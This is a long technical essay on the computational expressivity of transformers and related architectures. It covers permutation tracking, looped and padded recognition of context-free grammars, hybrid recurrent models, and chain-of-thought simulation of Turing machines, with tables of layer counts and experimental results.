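Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out this scheme for any regular language. At the start of each round, each active position holds the product of a block of the list. An attention head fetches the product from the previous active position, and the feed-forward network combines the two products. For permutations of five items, combining them takes a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Half the active positions then become inactive, and the rest hold products of blocks twice as long.

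If every layer has its own weights, each round takes four layers and the whole model needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a looped version, which runs the same eight layers once per round and then nine final layers. Its rounds take more layers because the shared layers can't have the round number built in. They compute which positions stay active by counting the active positions so far and checking whether the count is even.

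| Permutations in the list | Rounds | Layers with separate weights | Layer steps in the looped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 17 | 33 |
| 64 | 6 | 29 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 89 |

If each layer has its own weights, longer lists require a family of models. The looped version uses one set of weights for lists of every length, but it must run its loop more times as the list grows, and the number of bits it needs for each number still grows logarithmically with the list's length.

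The formula also gives the longest list a model of fixed depth can handle: 64 permutations with 32 layers, and 262,144 with 80. Every four extra layers double the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal give somewhat higher limits, 107 and about 440,000, because they don't round up the number of rounds.

Log-depth transformers can also solve problems that are probably harder than any regular language, such as graph connectivity, which asks whether a directed network has a path from one point to another. The model computes which pairs of points are connected by a path of at most 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling the limit each round. By this method, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion, a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal call "practically unbounded". But for n points the construction also needs n³ blank tokens to hold intermediate results, so in practice the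 context window would run out long before the layers do. For 128 points, it needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, eight times as many as fit in a window of 256,000.

Transformers with logarithmic depth cannot recognise every context-sensitive language. Merrill and Sabharwal place these transformers in TC1, which is like TC0 except that its circuits may have logarithmic depth. A Turing machine can simulate such circuits with memory proportional to (log n)², so by the space hierarchy theorem the transformers cannot recognise some languages that need linear memory. They probably cannot recognise the language of the indexed grammar for satisfiable formulas either, because that would make P equal NP.

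### More layers or wider layers

A wider layer could merge more than two permutations at a time and so need fewer rounds, but its lookup table grows very quickly. Three permutations of five items have about 1.7 million combinations, and four have more than 207 million. Merrill and Sabharwal show that no polynomial width is enough at fixed depth unless TC0 = NC1.

A chain of thought of about log n tokens doesn't help either, because the number of possible chains is only polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit can test all of them in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. A chain as long as the list works, because the model can write down the new order after every step. For 1,024 permutations, it would write 1,024 orders, compared with a single pass through 45 layers.

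Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models to see what they learn. They used the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce, which are just as hard to track in theory. Each model trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and had to give the running product at every position. One series of models varied depth from 6 to 24 layers at width 512, and the other varied width from 128 to 1,024 with 6 layers. For each size, they recorded the furthest position at which the best of several training runs was still at least 95% accurate.

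If d is the number of layers, w the width and n that furthest position, the fitted lines are:

- for depth, d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)
- for width, n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

So n doubles with about every five extra layers, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven positions. Both lines give an n of about 23 for the model with 6 layers and width 512, which belongs to both series.

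The number of weights in a transformer's layers is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore costs about as many parameters as quadrupling the depth, which allows a direct comparison:

| Layers | Width | Parameters in the layers | Furthest position, from the fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 1× | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 4× | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | 4× | about 310 |

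The two larger models have the same parameter count, but one tracks about ten times as many permutations as the other. If the width trend held far outside the tested range, a 6-layer model would need a width of hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer model. Knowing only that a model is bigger is therefore not enough to predict its performance on this task. Tracking swaps mostly requires more sequential steps, which extra layers provide, while extra width lets the model do more within each step.

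The depth result is more convincing than the width result. The trained models needed 4.8 more layers each time the number of permutations doubled, close to the 4 needed by the construction with separate weights, and they needed fewer layers in total at these lengths. For 1,024 permutations, the fitted line gives 32 layers, while the construction needs 45.

Merrill and Sabharwal say their theory also predicts the exponential growth in width, but the theorem only rules out polynomial growth. A model with a fixed number of rounds could merge larger groups in each round, and its width would then grow exponentially in a root of n instead of in n. Four widths are too few to distinguish these growth rates. The experiments also don't test length generalisation, since no test sequence was longer than those in training.

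The depth line fits the pairing scheme, but other procedures could produce a similar slope. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined how language models trained or fine-tuned on five-item permutations compute their answers. Some had learned to combine stretches of the list in parallel across successive layers, much as in the construction. Others computed in their early layers whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar combining procedure to find the rest of the answer.

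The odd-or-even shortcut is easy to compute, but it only cuts the 120 possible orders to 60, and choosing among those is still NC1-complete. Models that learned the combining procedure alone tended to learn faster and generalise better. Which mechanism a model learned depended partly on its architecture and its earlier training. It is unknown whether language models use either mechanism to follow situations described in ordinary prose.

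For a different task, applying functions in sequence, the advantage of depth has been proved without relying on a conjecture. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied decoders, which are transformers with masked attention. They proved that a decoder with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier.

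Tracking swaps means composing many small functions, each with five possible inputs, while the decoders in this proof compose a fixed number of functions whose descriptions grow with the input. The bound also doesn't rule out that a decoder of polynomial width succeeds, so it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1.

The proof relies on masking, since an encoder, where every position sees the whole input, can solve a task of this kind while being exponentially shallower and smaller. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that similar bounds for encoders would be much harder to prove because they would imply lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that existing techniques can't handle.

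### Recurrent layers as a control

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state after each token, so a single layer can track swaps as the finite automaton does, for inputs of any length. Classical recurrent networks are slow to train because each update depends on the result of the previous one.

Linear recurrent networks avoid this by making each update a multiplication of the state by a matrix, usually with something added. Hardware can combine these updates in pairs, as it can with permutations, and finish in about log₂ n rounds. A single linear recurrent layer therefore has depth that grows with the input.

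Some linear recurrent layers still cannot track swaps because the matrices they can use are too limited. In S4, an early design, the matrix is the same at every step. In its successor, Mamba, the matrix depends on the input but only rescales each entry of the state separately, so it can't exchange two entries. Both models stay in TC0, like transformers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) described a small extension of such models, with more general input-dependent matrices, that learned to compose permutations with a single layer.

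Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, explain how a newer layer, Gated DeltaNet, can make a swap. Leaving aside the new information it adds at each step, the layer multiplies its state by

α(I − 2βkkᵀ)

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the current token, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. Take a state with two entries, 3 and 7, let k = (1, −1)/√2, and set α and β to the top of their range. The update exchanges the entries and gives 7 and 3. The original version of the layer has β in place of 2β. The same update then replaces both entries with their average, 5 and 5, and the order is lost for good. The factor of 2 lets the matrix have negative eigenvalues, which a swap requires.

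Merrill and colleagues also list two other recent designs, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM, whose matrices allow more state tracking than Mamba's. They note that the Gated DeltaNet layers in the large hybrid models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 lack the factor of 2. Making those models larger would not add the missing operation to their recurrent layers.

A recurrent network has a fixed-size state, so it can't hold an arbitrarily long list of bits and reliably look up any one of them later, whereas attention can read the bit directly from its position. Hybrid models contain both recurrent and attention layers.

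Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can also solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone, again assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. The input is a string of bits, five pointers into it and a list of pointer swaps, and the task is to report the bit that the first pointer indicates after the swaps. A hybrid can track the pointers with a recurrent layer and then look up the bit with attention, or it can fetch all five bits first and then swap those. If the input includes polynomially many blank tokens, hybrids can recognise every language in NC1, because attention can do Barrington's translation and the recurrent layers can track the resulting permutations.

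The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to give the value of one of five variables after a short program had swapped them around. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent and hybrid models stayed nearly perfect up to 128 swaps. Without the factor of 2, accuracy after 128 swaps fell to 36% for the hybrid and 22% for the recurrent model, where guessing gives 20%. The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up one of 128 bits, while the recurrent model scored 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Only the hybrid with the factor of 2 stayed close to perfect on programs that required both skills.

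### Whether hybrids scale better

To test hybrids at a larger scale, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It closely follows the transformer Olmo 3 7B, but has Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. It needed 49% fewer training tokens to match the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to match its loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on web text.

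They also trained smaller transformers and hybrids, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^0.22 + B/D^0.22

to the results, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A lower B means that the model needs less data to reach a given loss. B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. If the other constants were equal, this would cut the data needed by more than 40%. A, which plays the same role for parameters, was about the same for both. When the exponents were free to vary, they showed no clear difference between the architectures either, so hybrids seem to improve at the same rate from a better starting point.

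The hybrid's advantage is less certain at larger scales. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the projected loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to +0.06.

It is also unclear whether hybrids predict text better because they can track swaps. Merrill and colleagues suggest that text contains many small tasks and that a more expressive model can learn more of them from the same data, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. Tracking swaps might be expected to help with code, since running a program means tracking its variables. But the hybrid scored lower than the transformer on code after the main phase of training, 17.1 against 19.6, and only slightly higher after the next phase, 32.9 against 32.1. The Gated DeltaNet layers also replaced attention layers limited to the last 4,096 tokens, so part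 of the gain in text prediction may come from carrying information across longer stretches of text.

Better scaling here means lower loss for the same data, which is separate from computational class. In theory, the recurrent layers in even the 60-million-parameter hybrid can track five items through a list of any length, given enough precision. A fixed-depth transformer cannot do this at any size unless TC0 = NC1.

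## Recognising context-free grammars with loops and padding

Every regular language is also context-free, so a transformer that recognises all context-free languages must be able to track swaps. Every context-free language is also indexed, so a transformer that cannot recognise all context-free languages cannot recognise all indexed languages either.

Two small grammars show where the difficulty comes from. The first generates properly nested brackets of two kinds:

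- S → (S)S
- S → [S]S
- S → the empty string

The second generates strings of a's:

- S → SS
- S → a

The bracket grammar is unambiguous because each string has exactly one derivation tree, a diagram showing which symbol produced which. The second grammar is ambiguous. The string aaa has two trees, because the first S can cover one letter or two, and a string of 20 a's has about 1.8 billion. A general parsing method works only from the rules, so it can't rely on the obvious fact that the language contains every non-empty string of a's.

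### Visible and hidden brackets

A pushdown automaton needs its stack to check nested brackets, but a transformer can do it by counting. The depth at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The partner of a closing bracket is the most recent opening bracket whose depth is one greater. The string is well nested if each closing bracket is the same kind as its partner, and the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used this method in a two-layer transformer that generates nested brackets up to any chosen depth. According to *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026), a fixed-depth transformer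 with logarithmic precision can recognise nested brackets of any depth and any number of kinds.

This does not settle the matter for all context-free languages. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be made from a language of nested brackets by keeping only the strings that some finite automaton accepts, then replacing or erasing symbols. But the replacing and erasing hide the brackets. The two trees for aaa correspond to ((aa)a) and (a(aa)), but the input is just aaa. A recogniser has to work out whether there is any way to put the brackets back.

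### Cutting the tree in half

Jerad and colleagues repeat a block of layers more often for longer inputs, as in the looped transformer that tracks swaps, and append blank padding tokens to the input. Neither change adds parameters as the input grows. The model computes a vector at every padding token, which gives it more places to store intermediate results. Since the tokens are blank, the model can process them all in parallel instead of writing them one by one as in a chain of thought.

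Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding recognise exactly the languages in TC0. With a logarithmic number of loops as well, they recognise exactly those in TC1. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that with a constant number of bits of precision, the same looped models recognise only the languages in AC1, whose circuits lack majority gates. AC1 still contains every context-free language, so loops matter more than precision for recognising these languages.

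Merrill and Sabharwal had already listed context-free recognition among the problems that transformers with looping and padding can solve. Jerad and colleagues give an explicit algorithm and work out how much padding it needs.

The algorithm evaluates claims of the form "symbol A generates this stretch of the string". It needs a grammar in which every rule replaces a symbol with two symbols or one letter, a form that every context-free grammar can take. The grammar for a's already has this form. To check that S generates aaaa, the algorithm can split the string after the first, second or third letter and check that S generates each part.

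Splitting from the top is slow when the tree is lopsided. In a string of eight opening brackets followed by eight closing ones, the outer pair is correct only if the 14 symbols inside it are well nested, which depends on the 12 symbols inside those, and so on for eight levels. The algorithm can therefore also cut a piece out of the middle:

```
((((   (((())))   ))))
```

One claim is now that the eight middle symbols are well nested. The other is that the whole string is well nested if some well-nested string fills the gap. The algorithm can check both claims at once, and each involves eight symbols instead of 16. Further cuts leave pieces of four symbols and then two.

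A good cut always exists because every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size, as Camille Jordan proved in 1869. Isolating that node may take two cuts, so a string of N symbols needs about 2 log₂(2N) rounds, or 16 for 100 symbols and 22 for 1,000.

The transformer does not know where to cut, so it tries every cut at once. Some padding tokens represent claims and others represent ways of breaking a claim into two smaller ones. At the start, the model knows only the simplest claims, such as those about single letters, and marks the rest "unknown". Each loop then has two steps:

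1. Each token for a breakdown looks up its two smaller claims. It becomes true if both are true and false if either is false.
2. Each token for a claim looks up all its breakdowns. It becomes true if any of them is true and false if all are false.

After the last loop, the model reads off whether S generates the whole string.

A claim about a stretch has two endpoints, so there are about N² such claims. A claim with a gap has four endpoints, so there are about N⁴ of these. To break up a claim with a gap, the algorithm may have to choose another stretch between the outer and inner ones, which adds two more endpoints. It therefore needs about N⁶ padding tokens.

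### The cost of ambiguity

Unambiguous grammars need much less padding. For these, Jerad and colleagues adapt a 1991 method by Chytil, Crochemore, Monien and Rytter that works upwards from the letters. If a claim needs two smaller claims and the algorithm has already proved one of them, the larger claim depends only on the remaining one, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the larger claim to the remaining one. A claim is proved if a path of arrows leads from it to a claim that has already been proved.

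In an unambiguous grammar, at most one path connects any two claims. The paths from each claim therefore form a tree, which the transformer can search in a logarithmic number of loops. It then draws new arrows and repeats the search, a logarithmic number of times. Each arrow involves three positions, the two endpoints of the larger claim and the point where it splits, so N³ padding tokens are enough. The grammar for a's breaks the one-path rule even on aaa, because one path from the claim about the whole string to the claim about the middle letter goes through the first two letters and another goes through the last two.

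Linear grammars take even less computation to recognise. Each of their rules produces one letter and at most one further symbol, as in A → aB. One of the two smaller claims is therefore always about a single letter, so the algorithm can draw every arrow at the start and search once. The language aⁿbⁿ has an unambiguous linear grammar, but the full language of nested brackets has no linear grammar because it allows nested strings side by side.

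| Grammar | Loops | Padding tokens | Longest string for a 256,000-token window | The same with masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log N | N⁶ | 7 | 5 |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ | 63 | 22 |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | 505 | 63 |

The string lengths ignore constant factors. The padding counts assume that some attention heads can attend to the whole input. If every head attends only to earlier positions, as in most language models, the construction needs N times as much padding. An ordinary parsing program handles any context-free grammar in about N³ steps, so the general construction is of theoretical interest only. Another remedy is to build a stack into the attention mechanism, as *Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) does.

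The lay summary of *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* links these resource requirements to the way language models handle code well but sometimes struggle with ambiguous sentences. This is weak evidence, since code and ambiguous prose differ in many other ways.

Some languages need loops but no padding, such as the language of true Boolean formulas in postfix notation, where "1 or 0" becomes 1 0 ∨. The model can find the inputs of each operator by counting. An "or" with a true input is true. If one input is false, the "or" has the same value as its other input, so the model stores a pointer to that input. In each loop, the model also moves every pointer to wherever its target points, which doubles the distance it covers. A formula with N symbols therefore takes about log N loops. Evaluating formulas is NC1-complete, like tracking five items, so no fixed-depth transformer can do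 it unless TC0 = NC1.

### Looping and padding in trained models

Jerad and colleagues trained transformers with 1.2 million parameters to recognise six languages. Each model had two initial layers, two middle layers and two final layers. The fixed-depth version ran the middle layers once, while the looped version ran them about log N times with the same weights. A third version also had padding, in proportion to N. The models trained on a million strings of up to 50 symbols, and the test used 2,000 strings of up to 500. These are the best accuracies from five runs, in percent:

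| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Brackets of one kind | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Brackets of two kinds | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, ordinary notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Boolean formulas, postfix | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The two changes together added 4 points for brackets of two kinds, 4 for palindromes and 8 for postfix formulas. The postfix result fits the theory best, since postfix formulas require loops but no padding, and padding made no difference to them. Formulas in ordinary notation gained only 1 point, which is within sampling error on 2,000 strings.

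The experiment does not test the parsing algorithm, because the models had far too few padding tokens to run it. Even the version that needs the least padding requires N³ tokens with masked attention. No model recognised its language. The best score on aⁿbⁿ was 94%, although a fixed-depth transformer with suitable weights could recognise that language at every length.

### Grammars of limited depth

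Even without loops or padding, a transformer with more layers can parse more deeply nested strings. Besides their two-layer model, Yao and colleagues built one with D + 1 layers that recognises strings of any length with brackets nested at most D deep. In each layer, every unpaired bracket attends to the nearest unpaired bracket on either side and pairs up with it if the two match, so each layer removes the innermost remaining pairs. Yao and colleagues note that English sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep, so a limit on nesting is realistic for language.

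Limiting the depth also makes the language regular. With two kinds of bracket, a finite automaton needs one state for each possible stack of open brackets and one for rejecting, which comes to 16 states at depth 3, 128 at depth 6 and 8,192 at depth 12. With this method, extra layers let the model recognise larger regular languages, but any fixed number of layers fails at some depth.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied grammars, but only ones without recursion. Every path from the start symbol to a word has exactly d steps, so the language is finite. The paper's transformer predicts which words can come next. Its d transformer blocks work up the tree one level at a time. In each block, attention collects the children of a node, and a feed-forward network looks up the symbol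 that could have produced them. Another 5d + 7 feed-forward layers then work back down the tree to find the possible next words.

The attention in this construction depends only on position, so each block needs a separate attention head for every tree shape (the pattern of branches, without the symbols). With c shapes, at most B children per node and at most M rules per level, each later feed-forward layer needs up to 4cBM² neurons.

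With B = 3 and M = 20, the limit is 4,800 neurons per layer if all trees have the same shape. At the other extreme, the start symbol has three children and every node below it can have two or three, in any combination. Each of the three main branches of a depth-3 tree then has 12 possible shapes, so the whole tree has 12³ = 1,728. The number of shapes roughly cubes with each further level.

| Grammar depth | Transformer blocks | Later layers | Neurons per later layer, one shape | Number of varied shapes | Neurons per later layer, varied shapes |
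|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 22 | 4,800 | 1,728 | 8.3 million |
| 6 | 6 | 37 | 4,800 | about 2 × 10^88 | about 10^92 |
| 12 | 12 | 67 | 4,800 | about 10^64,410 | about 10^64,414 |

With a single tree shape, the number of layers grows much more slowly than sentence length as depth increases. If every node has three children, going from depth 3 to depth 12 lengthens sentences from 27 words to 531,441 but only triples the number of layers.

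With varied shapes, the construction is infeasible beyond very small depths. It improves on finite automata, as Nandakumar and colleagues claim, only when there are few shapes. They estimate the number of states in an automaton as the number of grammar symbols to the power d. With two symbols per level, that gives about 1.8 million states at depth 6, compared with 10^92 neurons for the construction. They acknowledge that the dependence on c makes their bounds loose for real text.

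### How trained transformers come to parse

Trained transformers handle many tree shapes without a separate head for each. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) trained models the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, on artificial grammars with six levels of rules. The strings were up to 729 symbols long, and the hardest grammar could probably generate more than 10^80 of them. The models continued unfinished strings almost perfectly. A model with only about 100,000 parameters was enough for a much simpler grammar drawn from a collection of parsed English sentences.

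Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. The probes identified the grammar symbols above each letter almost perfectly, although the models were trained only on the finished strings. The information about a symbol was concentrated at the end of the stretch it generated, and attention tended to link the ends of neighbouring stretches. Parsing programs based on dynamic programming combine neighbouring stretches in a similar way. They store each partial result once and reuse it in every tree that contains it, so they don't have to compute each tree separately.

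Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, examined how such a procedure develops during training and compared it with the inside-outside algorithm, which makes the best possible prediction of a missing word when the grammar is known. The inside pass works up from the words and computes how likely each symbol is to generate each stretch of words. The outside pass then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to discard readings that fit only locally.

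The grammar had three levels of rules, eight symbols per level and two or three children per node, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence. They trained on all shapes, but the test used only trees in which every node has three children. About one in 8,000 training sentences has this shape.

The models learned in stages. At first they used only the two preceding words and could not tell whether the last three words formed one group or only the last two did. Their uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. Then they learned to recognise the preceding group, which resolved the ambiguity and left about two likely words. In the later stages they used the second and third levels of rules. Parley's snapshot of the final stage came after about 2.1 million training steps, or 270 million sentences.

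In probes of 6- and 12-layer models, information about the highest symbols in the tree became available around the middle layer. The later layers then gradually improved the prediction, much like an outside pass. When every tree had the same shape, three layers were enough, and each added one level of rules.

On varied trees, three-layer models never reached the final stage, even when Parley made them much wider and trained them for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six-layer models trained better and more reliably. A 12-layer model did no better than those with six, but it was only half as wide. Suitable weights may exist even where training failed to find them, but the results match those of the swap experiments, where extra width was a poor substitute for extra layers. More data took a model to the next level of rules only if it had enough layers.

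Each of these models learned one grammar from a huge number of examples, which is a different task from following a new grammar given in a prompt. The grammars also had a fixed depth, so their languages were finite and therefore regular. The experiments show how transformers parse, but they cannot show that a model can recognise a non-regular language.

### From context-free to indexed grammars

Nobody appears to have published a comparable construction for mildly context-sensitive or indexed grammars, but one should be possible for linear indexed grammars. Complexity theorists have long known that a program with logarithmic memory can reduce recognition for any linear indexed grammar to recognition for a context-free one, so linear indexed languages are also in TC1. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, a transformer with polynomial padding and a logarithmic number of loops can therefore recognise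 each of these languages.

Linear indexed grammars would probably need much more padding than context-free grammars. A symbol in a linear indexed grammar can generate text on both sides of a gap, so even a basic claim has four endpoints instead of two. If the method of Jerad and colleagues carried over directly, all the exponents would double, and the general case would need about N^12 padding tokens. A window of 256,000 tokens would then be enough only for strings of at most two symbols.

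For indexed grammars in general, such a construction would prove that P = NP, because one of them generates the tables of satisfiable formulas.

The parsing algorithm fails here because of the copied stacks. In a context-free grammar, whether a symbol can generate a stretch of the string depends only on the symbol and the stretch, so about N² claims cover every tree. In an indexed grammar, the answer also depends on the stack the symbol inherited, and symbols far apart in the string may have to inherit the same stack. A table with 40 variables allows 2^40 stacks of truth values, so the algorithm would need about a trillion versions of each claim.

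## Simulating a linear-bounded automaton in written steps

A linear-bounded automaton can search the trillion possible assignments for a table with 40 variables while storing only one at a time. It writes down an assignment, checks every clause against it and, if any clause fails, overwrites the assignment with the next one.

Attention lets a transformer read any earlier position in one step, while a tape head moves one cell at a time. But the transformer can't overwrite tokens, and it updates each position only as many times as it has layers. A chain of thought gets around these limits by letting the model write a later token that supersedes an earlier one.

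### Keeping a log of changes

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) used this idea to simulate any Turing machine with one written token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

To choose the next token, the model needs the current state, which is in the last token, and the symbol under the head. To find the symbol, the model adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that cell. The symbol written at that step is still in that cell. If the head has never been there before, the model reads the symbol from the input.

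Take an automaton that recognises aⁿbⁿcⁿ by going back and forth over the string. On each trip it changes one a to X, one b to Y and one c to Z. Its run on aabbcc begins like this:

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where the model finds it | Token written (state, symbol, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | input | find b, X, right |
| 2 | 2 | a | input | find b, a, right |
| 3 | 3 | b | input | find c, Y, right |
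| 4 | 4 | b | input | find c, b, right |
| 5 | 5 | c | input | return, Z, left |
| 6 | 4 | b | token 4 | return, b, left |
| 7 | 3 | Y | token 3 | return, Y, left |
| 8 | 2 | a | token 2 | return, a, left |
| 9 | 1 | X | token 1 | find a, X, right |
| 10 | 2 | a | token 8 | find b, X, right |
| 11 | 3 | Y | token 7 | find b, Y, right |
| 12 | 4 | b | token 6 | find c, Y, right |

At step 7 the input still has a b in cell 3, but token 3 overrides it. The second trip marks the remaining letters, and a final sweep finds only Y's and Z's before the end of the string. The automaton accepts after 23 steps, so the model writes 23 tokens.

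The difficult part is matching cell numbers across steps. Attention computes averages, so at step i it gives the tape head's position h as h/i, whose denominator changes at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal put h/i and 1/i into one vector and rescale it to length 1. The rescaling cancels i, so a given cell produces the same vector at every step, and two vectors have a similarity of exactly 1 only if they represent the same cell.

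The similarity between neighbouring cells is very close to 1, though. It is 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, and for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³. In the sixteen-bit format bfloat16, the similarity of cells 4 and 5 would round to 1. The number of bits the construction needs therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of the run's length. The construction also assumes hard attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

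### How much each number of tokens adds

If a Turing machine decides a language in t steps, a transformer can decide it with about t written tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper bounds on the memory and time a Turing machine needs to simulate a chain of t tokens. It can use about t cells of memory by storing the tokens and recomputing each pass from scratch, since a single pass needs only logarithmic memory. The time bound is about (n + t)², apart from logarithmic factors, because each new token can attend to all the earlier ones.

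A transformer that writes a logarithmic number of tokens therefore stays in L, though the TC0 bound is tighter. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem that such a short chain would help solve.

With a linear number of tokens, the model can recognise every regular language by writing the finite automaton's state after each input symbol, as it does when tracking swaps. It can also do anything else a Turing machine can do in linear time. Every language it recognises with that many tokens is context-sensitive, because the tokens fit on a tape of linear length. It can recognise all context-free languages only if near-quadratic time is enough for them, and the fastest general method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

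With polynomially many tokens, the model recognises exactly the languages in P, which include all context-free and linear indexed languages. The model can also take an arbitrary context-free grammar as part of its input and check whether the grammar generates a given string.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, compared token budgets between these points. They proved that a transformer can decide strictly more languages with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens than with r(n), for any reasonable r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0. For example, it can decide more languages with n^1.01 tokens than with n.

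The simulations in the two directions give only a coarse version of the result that transformers can compute more by writing more tokens. A Turing machine running in time t³ can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens. Turing machines running in time t⁹ can solve strictly more problems, and transformers that write t⁹ tokens can simulate them. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t.

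Le and colleagues sharpen the result by padding the input with blanks, showing that n² tokens can decide some languages that n tokens cannot. Suppose instead that n tokens could decide every language that n² tokens can, and take a language that a model decides with n³ tokens. For a string of 100 symbols, the model uses a million tokens. Adding 1,000 blanks makes the string 1,100 symbols long, and a million is less than 1,100². By the assumption, another transformer can decide the padded string with about 1,100 tokens. A model given the original string can write the 1,000 blanks itself and then do the same, using about 2,100 tokens in all, well below 100² = 10,000. So n² tokens could also decide every language that n³ tokens can. Repeating the argument eventually implies that n tokens can decide every language that n⁹ tokens can, which contradicts the coarse result.

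Proofs of hierarchy theorems usually use a machine that simulates every other machine from its description and then gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues avoided that method because it is unclear what it would mean for one transformer to take another as input. Their proof shows that the extra languages exist, but it doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra tokens.

### Using the window as a tape

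A log of changes grows with the length of the run, even if the automaton reuses the same few cells. An automaton with 20 cells, 10 states and 4 tape symbols has 10 × 20 × 4²⁰ configurations, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴. It can run for nearly that many steps before it has to stop or repeat a configuration, and no context window could hold a log that long.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that the context window needs to be only as long as the tape being simulated. They considered transformers with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter, which read only the last s(n) tokens but may write as many as they like. If s(n) is at least the input length n, these transformers recognise exactly the languages that a Turing machine can decide with about s(n) cells of tape.

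The easy direction is simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. The machine stores the last s(n) tokens, computes the next one, drops the oldest and repeats, which takes memory proportional to s(n).

For the other direction, Li and Wang go through the Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. It removes a symbol from the front at each step and adds one at the back. A sliding window does the same, because whenever the model writes a token, the oldest one drops out. The queue holds the whole tape, starting with the cell under the head. The first five steps of the run on aabbcc look like this, leaving out the states and the end marker:

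```
a a b b c c      start
a b b c c X      step 1 writes X
b b c c X a      step 2 writes a
b c c X a Y      step 3 writes Y
c c X a Y b      step 4 writes b
c X a Y b Z      step 5 writes Z; the head must now move left
b Z c X a Y      after copying c, X, a and Y
```

A move to the right takes one token because the next cell is already at the front of the queue. A move to the left requires cycling nearly the whole tape through the queue. The machine must also mark where to stop, which may take another pass but adds only a constant factor. The model can safely lose the oldest token because it has just written that cell's new contents at the other end.

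The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Each token contains a tape symbol and a state. The head fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and the feed-forward network looks up what to write next. For a longer input, only the position codes change, so that the head looks further back. An explicit formula gives the new codes. If the simulated machine is a universal Turing machine, a single transformer can run any automaton described in its prompt.

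Writing out a run of t(n) steps on s(n) cells takes on the order of t(n) · s(n) tokens. With 20 cells, a 400-step run takes about 8,000 tokens. If the automaton went through all 2.2 × 10¹⁴ configurations, the model would write about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take 1.4 million years at 100 tokens a second.

### Which languages a longer window covers

With a window proportional to n, a constant-size transformer recognises exactly the deterministic context-sensitive languages. Whether guessing would add any more is still open.

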